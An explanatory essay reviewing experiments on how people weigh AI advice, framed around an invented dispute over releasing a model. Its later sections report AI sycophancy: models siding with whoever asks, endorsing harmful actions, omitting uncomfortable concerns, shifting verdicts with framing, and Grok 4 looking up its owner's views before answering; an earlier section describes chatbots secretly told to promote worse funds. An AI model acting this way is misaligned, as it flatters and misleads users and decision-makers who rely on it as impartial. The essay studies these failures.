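Explaining an AI's recommendation doesn't reliably keep people from relying on it too much. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Checking an AI's verdict on whether a model is ready for release takes nearly as much work as making the decision from scratch, so a good explanation is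 more likely to make readers over-rely on the verdict than to help them catch its mistakes.

Professionals also ignore good advice. In another trial that *AI Consilium* describes, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. This suggests that automation bias is not the only danger.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that having people decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance. Every experiment that measures the weight people give to advice already does this, because the measure requires a first estimate. These experiments may therefore understate how much an AI verdict influences a director who reads it before thinking seriously about the question herself.

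### When a human and an AI disagree

A few experiments have set a human's judgement directly against an AI's. One pair asked whether an employee is justified in refusing to help a colleague who has repeatedly behaved selfishly toward others. People are reluctant to take sides on this question, and most participants rated the refusal close to neutral.

In the first experiment in *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, participants then saw a manager's judgement that the refusal was good or bad. Each participant was randomly assigned a human or an AI manager. Participants were slightly less willing to accept negative judgements, but whether a human or an AI gave them made no significant difference.

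The second experiment showed participants two evaluators, one who approved of the refusal and one who condemned it. The pair could be a human and an AI, two humans or two AIs. Participants favoured the AI only when it approved and the human disapproved. When the AI disapproved and the human approved, they did not favour the human. They also showed no clear preference when both evaluators were humans or both were AIs.

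The researchers suggest that a human who approves of the refusal may seem to endorse retaliation, whereas an AI that approves may seem to be applying a rule. They offer this only as a possibility, since they didn't measure what motives participants inferred. The idea has some support from *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), in which 35% of participants who considered AI as an enforcer of moral rules mentioned its lack of ulterior motives. But it doesn't fit all of the disagreement results. If participants found an AI's approval especially acceptable, they should also have favoured the approving AI over the disapproving one, and they showed no clear sign of doing so. Perhaps they also reacted against the human's disapproval because it looked harsh beside the AI's impersonal approval.

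The favoured arrangement matches the head of product's case, in which an AI recommends going ahead and human colleagues object. If the finding carried over, AI verdicts would help the side that wants permission more than the side that wants to wait. The safety team could commission their own AI analysis, which might well recommend a delay, but they would gain nothing from the fact that an AI produced it.

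This result comes from only one condition of one experiment. The participants were judging something an employee had already done, not a risk the company was about to take, and approving of a refusal to help is an unusual form of permission. They also started with nearly neutral views, unlike people in a release dispute. The result is a good reason to test permissive and restrictive AI verdicts separately, but it doesn't show that people give more weight to permissive ones.

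A larger study found no preference between a judge's advice and an AI's. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, asked people in Japan to act as jurors in a murder case. An experienced judge recommended prison and an AI recommended a suspended sentence, or the other way round. Participants then chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

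Mitigating circumstances mattered a great deal. The average was 3.43 when the defendant had killed an abusive husband and 5.20 when she had killed a husband whose chronic illness had exhausted her patience. The source of the prison recommendation made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, the researchers analyzed responses from 787 people after excluding 948 who had failed at least one check of whether they had read the case. A second experiment, with 1,731 participants and a different murder, also found no preference for either source.

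Watamura and colleagues suggest that jurors may treat an AI's opinion as equal to a judge's. But the scores would look the same if jurors had ignored both, and contradictory recommendations give them a good reason to do so. The study had no group of jurors without advice, so it can't distinguish between these two explanations. Participants also read that the judge and the AI had received the same information about the defendant, which nobody could honestly say about the head of product's analysis.

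### How the experts react

The safety team are also advisers, so an AI verdict is effectively a check on their work. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) reports four experiments by Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira on how advisers respond to such checks. Each involved roughly 180 to 300 adults. Participants in the first experiment had worked as advisers, and those in the others imagined being advisers in fields such as finance, travel and nutrition. All read that a client had taken their advice and then sought a second opinion.

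Advisers were less motivated to keep working with clients who had consulted an AI than with those who had consulted another human, and they saw those who had used an AI as less competent and less warm. This happened even when the client had used the AI only for background information. Spassova and Palmeira attribute the reaction to professional identity. They argue that advisers feel insulted at being compared to AI because they consider it much less capable than a trained professional.

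These clients were imagined, and the researchers don't know how long such resentment would last in a real working relationship. A safety team also can't drop the head of product as a client. But it could put less effort into explaining its concerns to her, and then an analysis she commissioned to settle the argument would leave the leadership group knowing less about the risks.

### From one person's estimate to a group's decision

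In most of these experiments, one person receives advice from one adviser and decides alone. How a shift in individual estimates will affect a group's decision is hard to predict. Suppose five directors think that the new model needs 8, 6, 5, 1 and 0 more weeks of testing, and each will vote to release now if her estimate drops below three weeks. The proposal to release loses three to two. Then an analysis recommends no further testing. If all five give it a weight of 0.30, the weight given to advice from "people" in the photograph experiment, the third director's estimate falls to 3.5 weeks and the vote doesn't change. If they give it 0.45, the algorithm's weight in the same experiment, her estimate falls to 2.75 weeks and the release goes ahead. If she had started at six weeks, neither weight would have changed the outcome.

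Those weights come from strangers guessing about a photograph, so they are a poor basis for predicting a real vote. Directors also talk to each other. One might ask what the AI had read, and the others might immediately discount its analysis. Or two might cite it confidently while a third keeps her doubts to herself. The average weights can't show which is more likely, because the participants never met.

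The participants' incentives also differed from those in organizational disputes. In many of these experiments, they earned more for a correct answer and had no other reason to prefer one number to another. A director whose bonus depends on a launch has a reason to like an analysis that recommends it. If she moves all the way to its conclusion, the measure gives a weight of one, the same as for a director who had no interest in the launch and thought the AI was right.

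## Experiments and surveys on whether people think AI is neutral

Testing whether people give an AI's advice more weight because they believe the AI is neutral requires changing that belief while keeping the advice the same. Two experiments from 2026 come close to doing this. In one, researchers told people that a chatbot's owner profits from their choice, which had no detectable effect. In the other, researchers told people that a chatbot is biased against their political party, which cut the chatbot's influence by about a quarter.

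### How impartial people think AI is

People's opinion of AI's fairness depends partly on what they were just thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a preregistered survey experiment by Florian Stoeckel and colleagues with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents estimated how likely they would be to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, once with an AI system deciding and once with human recruiters. Those who answered about humans first were less worried about discrimination by AI, while those who answered about AI first were more worried about discrimination by humans.

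Both shifts make sense if respondents already thought humans were more likely to discriminate and exaggerated the difference once they had something to compare. The university's announcements don't include effect sizes, so the shifts may be small. The survey measured worry rather than deference, and an applicant who worries less about an AI might still ignore its recommendations. The answers also concern equal treatment rather than any stake the AI or its maker might have.

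The finding does bear on how the head of product introduced her analysis. Her covering note told colleagues that everyone was too close to the question, which got them thinking about human bias just before they read the AI's conclusion. In the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI may dwell on human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair. His respondents' answers shifted when the order of two questions changed, even though they learned nothing about any actual system.

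Similarly, research on the allocation of scarce resources shows that laypeople value impartiality in these decisions and think AI is more capable of it than human decision-makers.

But people can see a human as more objective than AI when they have less reason to suspect that human than they would a recruiter. In a German experiment in February 2024, 1,059 adults read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed either to an AI chatbot or to a scientist with a professor's title. Participants thought the scientist was more objective, though the researchers had expected the opposite. They also rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 on a seven-point scale, against 5.11) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96). They had no particular reason to think the scientist had something to gain, whereas everyone in the invented company knows that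 the safety team does.

### A chatbot with a stated motive

Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, had earlier tried to change people's beliefs about an AI's motives directly. They told participants that a mental-health chatbot was caring, that it was manipulative, or that it had no motives, then had them all talk to the same chatbot. Most of those told it was caring agreed afterwards, and those told it had no motives said it had none. But according to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI*, only 24% of those told it was trying to manipulate them into buying its service saw it as malicious.

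So people will believe that a chatbot has no motives if someone tells them so. But participants who heard that it was caring rated it as more trustworthy and more effective than those who heard that it was neutral. This suggests that people don't value the absence of a motive above everything else.

Someone looking for emotional support may want warmth more than detachment, so directors weighing a release might produce a different ranking. The experiment also used GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. It measured impressions of the chatbot and the tone of the conversations, but not whether anyone took the chatbot's advice on a disputed question.

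### A chatbot whose owner profits

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested advice on a choice that involved real money and had a right answer. In each of six periods, each investor received 100 units of experimental currency, decided how many to put into an index fund, and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

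For each purchase of x units, an investor keeps (x − 2) × 0.91 with A and (x − 6) × 0.97 with B, before any movement in the index. A is better at 50 units (43.68 versus 42.68), but B is better at 80 (71.78 versus 70.98). The index multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't depend on how the index performs or on the investor's appetite for risk. A is better for anyone who invests 66 units or fewer, and B is better for everyone else.

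Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Other investors first chatted with an adviser who had a reason to promote one of the funds, picked at random. For some, the adviser was a chatbot running GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had secretly told to promote that fund. They described the chatbot to some of these investors simply as an AI adviser. They told others that it was their bank's, and that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. A further group chatted with a human participant who they knew would receive such a bonus. The researchers also ran a smaller, exploratory version with people who said they worked as financial advisers.

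| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no owner mentioned | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Layperson with a disclosed bonus | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Financial adviser with a disclosed bonus | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

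Greubel and colleagues had predicted that the bank's interest would make investors more sceptical, but the two chatbots were about equally persuasive. Both misled many investors who would probably have chosen correctly alone. Among those who had invested enough for provider B to be better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but fewer than half did when either chatbot promoted A.

Investors told about the bonus had good reason to discount the chatbot's advice. If the bank was as likely to profit from one fund as from the other, the chatbot's recommendation gave no information about which fund was better. Its arguments might still have helped, but investors would have had to check them against the fees.

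Human advisers with a disclosed bonus moved investors less than the bank's chatbot did. Every human adviser had a bonus, so the experiment can't show how persuasive the same people would have been without one, or whether people discount a human's motives and overlook a machine's. The chatbot also argued better, according to GPT-5 mini, which rated the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 9 without being told whether the adviser was human. AI advice averaged 6.22 and human advice 4.73. A model might rate its own prose too highly, but a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results.

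Controlling for these scores reduced the AI's advantage in steering investors from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, but the advantage was 6.3 points when Greubel and colleagues also controlled for features such as tone. They do not rule out that the AI label itself suggested expertise or objectivity.

The study's design limits what it can show about neutrality in two ways. The researchers ran the versions one after another on different days instead of randomly assigning participants to them, so the groups may have differed. They also asked investors how satisfied they were with the advice and how much they thought it influenced them, but not whether they thought the adviser was impartial. Some may have read about the bank's bonus and still believed that its chatbot was impartial.

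### A chatbot accused of taking sides

For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one view that orthodox academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to persuade the participant of the economists' view without making anything up.

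Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw no information about bias. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, with no particular direction given. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their party. Republicans read about left-leaning media and academic sources, and Democrats read about cable news and conservative websites. Half of those told about the training data also read about political donations by Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes ChatGPT, and saw a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi.

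Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the warning about training data and by 0.86 after the version that included Altman. The Altman version reduced the persuasion by 28% (plausible range 16–40%) and cut the share of people who completely gave up their original view from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warning about bias in no particular direction made almost no difference.

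The stronger warning led participants to write and argue more. They seem to have treated the chatbot as an opponent, since they would have had little reason to write or argue more if they had dismissed it as unreliable. The safety team might treat an AI verdict the same way if it suspected the verdict of favouring the launch.

The warnings could have this effect because many people began without a firm opinion. Most participants who saw no warning had no strong views about ChatGPT's politics, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it biased against their party. DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that perceived neutrality may be one reason chatbots are currently persuasive. They also note that an earlier study measured beliefs about AI neutrality without changing them, so it couldn't rule out other explanations for their link with persuasion.

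### Why one warning worked and the other didn't

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The experiments measured different things, so they can only be compared roughly, but a 28% reduction in the neutral chatbot's influence would have shrunk the gap in the fund experiment by about 15 percentage points, from 52.8 to about 38. Judging by the standard errors that Greubel and colleagues report, the bank's interest is unlikely to have shrunk it by more than about 7 points.

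One difference is that party loyalty arouses stronger feelings than a bank's fees. People may tolerate an adviser who makes money from them more readily than one who belongs to the opposing party. The stronger warning made participants more argumentative, which fits this explanation. But if the explanation is right, the warning should also have had the most effect on strong partisans and on people who particularly disliked the opposing party, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant evidence of either pattern. Their experiment may have been too small to detect such differences.

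The warnings also differed in whether they revealed the direction of the bias. Investors knew that the bank would profit from one of the funds but not which one, while partisans knew which way ChatGPT was supposed to lean. The political experiment directly supports the idea that this difference mattered, since a warning that named a direction weakened persuasion and one that named no direction had almost no effect. However, the warning without a direction was also milder, because it mentioned efforts to correct bias.

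A shopping study may count against this explanation. According to Greubel and colleagues, Salvi and colleagues found that persuasive chatbots led more people to choose sponsored products, and that explicitly disclosing the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect. If shoppers could see which products had sponsors, they knew the direction of the bias and followed the advice anyway.

Salvi's result fits better with a distinction between a chatbot's owner and the chatbot itself. People who learn of the bank's interest or a product's sponsorship learn who gains, but not that the answer in front of them is slanted. The political warning, by contrast, claimed that skewed training data would produce skewed answers. Adding Altman's donations, a fact about the man in charge, reduced persuasion only slightly further, from 0.93 points to 0.86, and that difference could easily be chance.

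On this reading, people don't readily infer from an owner's stake that a chatbot's answer is slanted, but they do respond when told that the answer itself favours one side. If so, a chatbot can keep its influence after people learn of its owner's stake, as long as they still think it is even-handed.

Participants' prior beliefs could also explain some of the difference. The investors had only just seen the fees and had no position to defend, while everyone in the political experiment already disagreed with ChatGPT. A warning about the source gives people who already disagree a reason to keep a view they don't want to give up. In the invented company, the safety team resembles the partisans, and a director with no firm view resembles the investors. If the results carried over, reminding everyone that the head of product is responsible for the launch date would strengthen the safety team's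 opposition and leave the undecided director as easy to persuade as before.

Small changes to the fund experiment could separate several of these explanations. Researchers could tell some investors which fund paid the bank, and tell others that the bank had instructed its chatbot to recommend that fund. If only learning about the instruction reduced the chatbot's influence, that would strongly support the idea that people distinguish between the chatbot and its owner. To test the effect of prior opinions, researchers could ask some investors to choose a fund and explain their choice before talking to the chatbot.

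### An AI's name in place of an expert's

If people defer to AI because it seems neutral, advice should persuade them more when they think it came from an AI than when they think it came from a person. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message about one of four policies: geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes, or the liability of social media platforms. An AI wrote every message, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

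The messages changed support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference to that change. Support moved about one point less with the AI label than with the human expert label, with a plausible range from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. Any advantage from the AI label was therefore probably less than a tenth of the messages' total effect. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the messages were. Most participants had noticed the label, since 92% of those shown one believed it.

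Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points, but party, education, prior knowledge of the topic and experience with AI made no significant difference.

These results are strong evidence against a general advantage for advice labeled as AI, but weaker evidence about disputes. The researchers deliberately chose policies that didn't divide people along party lines, so readers had little reason to wonder which side a human expert was on. An adviser's neutrality should matter most when people distrust the alternatives. Both labels also claimed expertise, which may have mattered more to readers than whether the expert was human. And the data are from 2024, when fewer people had much experience with AI.

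A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, also found no general advantage for AI. It combined 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators were about equally able to change attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do.

People sometimes prefer a human source even when they might be expected to distrust one. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports a study in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human, even though a reputation for neutrality should be especially useful with people who suspect that human authorities are lying to them.

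AI labels can matter more on pictures than on written arguments. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, a modest but clear effect. This probably has little to do with neutrality, because a label on an image gives viewers reason to doubt that the pictured event happened, while a label on a written argument doesn't change how good the argument is.

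### Biased recommendations in hiring

An AI's reputation for impartiality could also discourage people from checking it for bias, even if that reputation didn't make them more willing to agree with any single argument. Hiring is useful for studying this because researchers can bias the recommendations and see whether anyone corrects them.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with AI recommendations, some of which were biased. According to HR Dive, participants who worked with severely biased models made decisions only slightly less biased than the recommendations. Wilson said people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases unless those biases were obvious. This fits the results on political bias, since participants resisted only when they could see which way the AI leaned.

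The EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, reports an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI designed to be fair as one that wasn't. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but didn't remove the influence of their own prejudices.

Neither result proves that people thought the biased AI was neutral, since they may not have considered its neutrality. A recruiter who sees one recommendation at a time would also struggle to notice a pattern that appears only across many applicants. The leadership group would find a slant even harder to notice, because the directors would see only one recommendation about one release.

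### Whether the belief causes the deference

Much of the evidence linking perceived neutrality to trust is correlational. In the sunscreen experiment, people who thought their source was objective also tended to think it was trustworthy, and the relationship was extremely strong (standardized coefficient 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match). Differences in perceived objectivity also accounted statistically for most of the scientist's advantage over the chatbot. But participants rated objectivity, trustworthiness and credibility in the same questionnaire, after reading the information, so someone with a good general impression of the source may have rated it highly on all three.

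The same German team had already tried to lower the chatbot's perceived objectivity in an experiment with 508 adults. Some participants read a disclaimer warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. The disclaimer barely changed how objective they thought the chatbot was, and it had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or credible they found it. More than half the participants failed a check of whether they had noticed the relevant information, but excluding them didn't change the conclusion. Because the disclaimer hardly affected perceived objectivity, the experiment can't show how lowering perceived objectivity would affect trust.

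*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reports an experiment in which 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who thought the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes toward AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Among those who thought it came from humans, trust in humans had no such link to performance. But a positive attitude toward AI can include thinking it clever, useful or fair, and the correlation doesn't show which of these beliefs is linked to worse performance.

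Of these studies, the political experiment provides the best evidence that beliefs about an AI's neutrality change how far people follow it. The researchers assigned the warnings at random, and the warnings changed what people thought of ChatGPT's politics and made it less persuasive. But the effects of perceived neutrality and perceived accuracy are hard to separate. Someone who learns that a model's training data are skewed has reason to think it inaccurate as well as biased, and the stronger warning slightly lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots to provide reliable information.

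The size of the effect is also uncertain. Most of ChatGPT's persuasive effect remained after the stronger warning, so its reputation for political balance can't have been the main source of its influence unless many participants disbelieved the warning. Some certainly missed it, since only 76% to 80% of participants in each group could later say correctly whether they had read about a bias and which one. Among people who did come to see ChatGPT as biased, persuasion may have fallen by more than 28%.

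There is no comparable evidence that the narrower belief, that an AI has nothing to gain, has an effect. In the closest test, the fund experiment, disclosing an interest did not reduce the chatbot's influence. If both results carry over to release decisions, an objector in the invented company would do better to tell the directors that the AI was never given the list of unfinished tests than to point out who wants the launch. The missing list gives the directors a reason to think the AI's conclusion is biased toward release.

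## Tests of whether a model's conclusion depends on who asks and how

People discount a chatbot's advice when they hear that its answers favour one side. In one respect, it is easier to test whether a model favours the person asking than whether a human adviser does. A researcher can put the same dispute to a model thousands of times, changing only who appears to be asking and starting each attempt with no memory of the others.

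### How a model could learn to agree

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train chatbots on human approval. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers like it more often. If people sometimes pick an answer because it agrees with them, this training also makes the model more likely to agree with users.

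Even a slight preference for agreeable answers could have a large effect. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two equally good answers, but people pick the agreeable one 55% of the time. In a common form of this training, the ideal result multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(1/β), where β controls how far the model can drift from its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, a typical value, the multiplier is about 7.4, so the model would give the agreeable answer 88% of the time. People's recorded choices do seem to lean this way. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the human preference datasets it examined rewarded answers that protect the user's self-image.

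But approval training may not be the main cause of sycophancy. Before training a model on approval, developers train it to predict text and then to imitate example conversations. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. After the imitation stage, the models' scores on three tests of sycophancy were already at least 92% of their scores after approval training. Approval training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Even the versions trained only to predict text agreed with users' stated opinions about 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a model with no lean.

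Approval could still have had an indirect effect, because larger chatbots that had gone through approval training wrote many of the example conversations. The three models were also far smaller than any a company would be likely to consult. If Yang and colleagues' finding also holds for larger models, a developer can't remove sycophancy just by collecting better ratings.

### Siding with the user

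Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorse what users have done, and how such endorsement affects users. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026, after a preprint in October 2025.

The researchers gave the models 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote on whether they were in the wrong. Members had judged every post's writer to be in the wrong, yet the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed potentially harmful actions 47% of the time, in a set that included a user who was considering pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

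The Reddit result doesn't by itself show that the models favoured users. A model answering at random would also clear about half of the writers, and the human rate was zero only because the researchers had chosen posts on that basis. But chance is a poor explanation for the results on general advice questions, where people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, appears to be an average of such percentage-point differences.

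Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a model that either took their side or didn't.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeing model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, a 25% increase. They were also 0.49 points, or 10%, less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where the feeling of being right rose by 43% and 62%, and willingness to make amends fell by 21% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those with the agreeing model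 apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those with the critical one.

Nobody received neutral advice, so these differences can't all be attributed to harm from flattery. Some may have come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. That doubt was probably justified in the imagined dilemmas, which came from posts whose writers the community had condemned, but nobody had independently judged who was right in the real conflicts.

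Participants often described the agreeing model as "objective," "fair," or "honest," and trusted it 6–9% more than the critical model. Agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, but the researchers measured this belief rather than assigning it, so it may not have caused the difference. Telling participants that the reply came from a person instead of an AI didn't significantly change how right they felt, even though they rated the supposed human more highly.

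These participants asked about their own conduct, so they resemble the head of product more than her colleagues. If a model's answer supported her, she might become surer of her case while believing that she had consulted an impartial source. The effect on a director is harder to predict, because the analysis supports someone else's case.

### The same dispute from both sides

A better test of favouritism is to put the same dispute to a model twice, once from each side. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 Reddit conflicts in which the community had cleared the original writer, pairing each post with a version told by the other party. The model had to either blame or clear each narrator, without explanation. If it cleared both, the researchers counted it as siding with whoever was asking.

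They also compared two ways of using each model. According to a review they cite, 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on the API, which software uses to send requests to a model. The head of product would probably type her question into the consumer app instead.

| Model | Cleared both sides through the API | Cleared both sides in the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
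| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four models cleared both sides about twice as often in the app as through the API, while DeepSeek did so far less often in the app. Apps add hidden instructions, possibly to use a warmer manner, but the study can't show which feature of the apps made the difference. Instructions can have a large effect. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a model given a strongly sycophantic persona cleared both sides in 998 of 1,591 similar pairs, or 63%. DeepSeek exceeded that rate through the API without such a persona, though the two studies aren't directly comparable.

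Chance explains little of this. Klem and Peters put each pair to the apps three times and got the same result every time for 91.4% of the pairs. But clearing both narrators isn't always a contradiction. When a model can only blame or clear the narrator, clearing both is the only way to indicate that nobody is to blame. The two versions also tell the story differently, so a human reader might sympathize with each narrator in turn.

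Christian and Mazor avoided both problems in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote 60 disputes, including workplace conflicts and quarrels over inheritance, with an account from each party based on the same facts. The model always saw both accounts in full and had to choose a side. They varied only which account was labeled "my side" and which came first.

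The labels strongly affected GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Calling a position the user's own raised the log odds of GPT-4.1 siding with it by 9.34 on average, and the shift was even larger for Qwen. A shift of 9.34 would take an otherwise undecided model from about a 1% chance of siding with a position when it belonged to the other party to about a 99% chance when it belonged to the user. But GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes, so its average is a poor guide to any single verdict.

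Asking for impartiality didn't solve the problem. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user, with an average shift of 5.94. Qwen remained strongly biased towards the user. If the head of product had asked the AI to be objective, her colleagues would have had little reason to trust the result more.

Hiding the user's identity worked better. The researchers showed each model the verdict of a copy that had read the same two accounts under labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted its copy's verdict 79% of the time, and its bias shrank considerably. Some bias remained, as it accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't.

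A leadership group could try something similar by entering both sides' cases into a new conversation under neutral labels. The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones might need the precaution less. The method also depends on someone including the safety team's case, which the head of product did not do.

### Changes in wording and in the material supplied

Verdicts can also change when nobody has told the model which side the user is on. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered how a personal conflict was told, including whose perspective the story took, while keeping the underlying conflict the same. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped most often, at 30.2% overall. In one comparison, 54.0% of them flipped, against 8.9% of verdicts that the other party was at fault.

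These flips didn't reliably help the person telling the story. For one conflict, the models changed their verdict 26 times, and 24 of those changes were from clearing the narrator to blaming them. The pattern suggests that wording matters most when a case is close. A release that has divided experienced colleagues for two weeks is probably a close case, so the head of product's wording may have mattered more than it would have for an obviously unsafe product.

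She asked whether the test results gave any reason to block the release. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that a model's stance on a moral dilemma can change depending on whether a proposal is worded positively or negatively, even if its answers hold steady under other changes, such as paraphrases or reordered instructions. The reasons a model gives may not match its verdict either, so a director can't rely on the explanation to reveal the problem. According to the paper, an analyst's phrasing could determine the recommendation a committee sees without anyone noticing. The test cases were moral dilemmas, though, and a model's assessment of test results might be more stable.

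Legal advice is closer to a commissioned analysis, because the client has a stake and gives a one-sided account. *DLawBench* (2026), a test built on simulated legal consultations, found that models could accept the client's view of the case without checking it, then use real legal knowledge to support it. The resulting advice could be wrong and still look professional. In the invented company, a model might likewise assume that the completed tests were the ones that mattered and assess them competently.

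Favouritism of this kind needn't involve open agreement. The forms of sycophancy classified in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) include leaving out uncomfortable concerns and using apparently balanced language to guide users towards the conclusion they prefer. The scoring rules in *FIGS* (2026) cover another form, in which the response opens with the user's favoured conclusion and an important constraint appears only later. A busy director who read only the opening of the head of product's two pages would miss such a constraint.

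Scores for longer answers also vary more between repeats than one-word verdicts do. When Klem and Peters asked for open-ended advice three times, their automated scoring gave the same result each time in 75.8% of cases, and in 66.5% when judging whether the reply softened its criticism. Someone who keeps asking therefore has a fair chance of getting a gentler answer to forward. However, another AI model did the scoring, and it agreed with the shared judgement of two human raters only 64–73% of the time, usually finding more sycophancy than they did.

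### Whether a model can have something like a stake

A chatbot doesn't get a bonus when a product launches, but if training has made it more likely to give answers that please people, its advice may resemble that of a consultant who hopes for repeat business and so tries to please the client, whatever the client wants. The same tendency would help the safety team if they asked for an analysis in favour of waiting.

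Whether this counts as a stake makes little difference to the directors. As with the engineer who had a launch bonus, the verdict is weak evidence if the AI would often have given it anyway.

A model might also favour its owner's views. In July 2025, soon after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, its visible reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found no instruction to do this in the hidden prompt that Grok disclosed. He suspected that the model searched for Musk's views because it could identify him as xAI's owner.

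xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later. When users asked Grok what it thought, the company said, the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but should find out what xAI or Musk had said and align itself with them. xAI said that it had changed the model's instructions to prevent this. The episode doesn't show that other models defer to their owners, or that anyone at xAI intended this one to. It does show that a model can treat its owner's views as a guide without an explicit instruction. Users discovered it because the search was visible, whereas the leadership group in the invented company would see only two finished pages.

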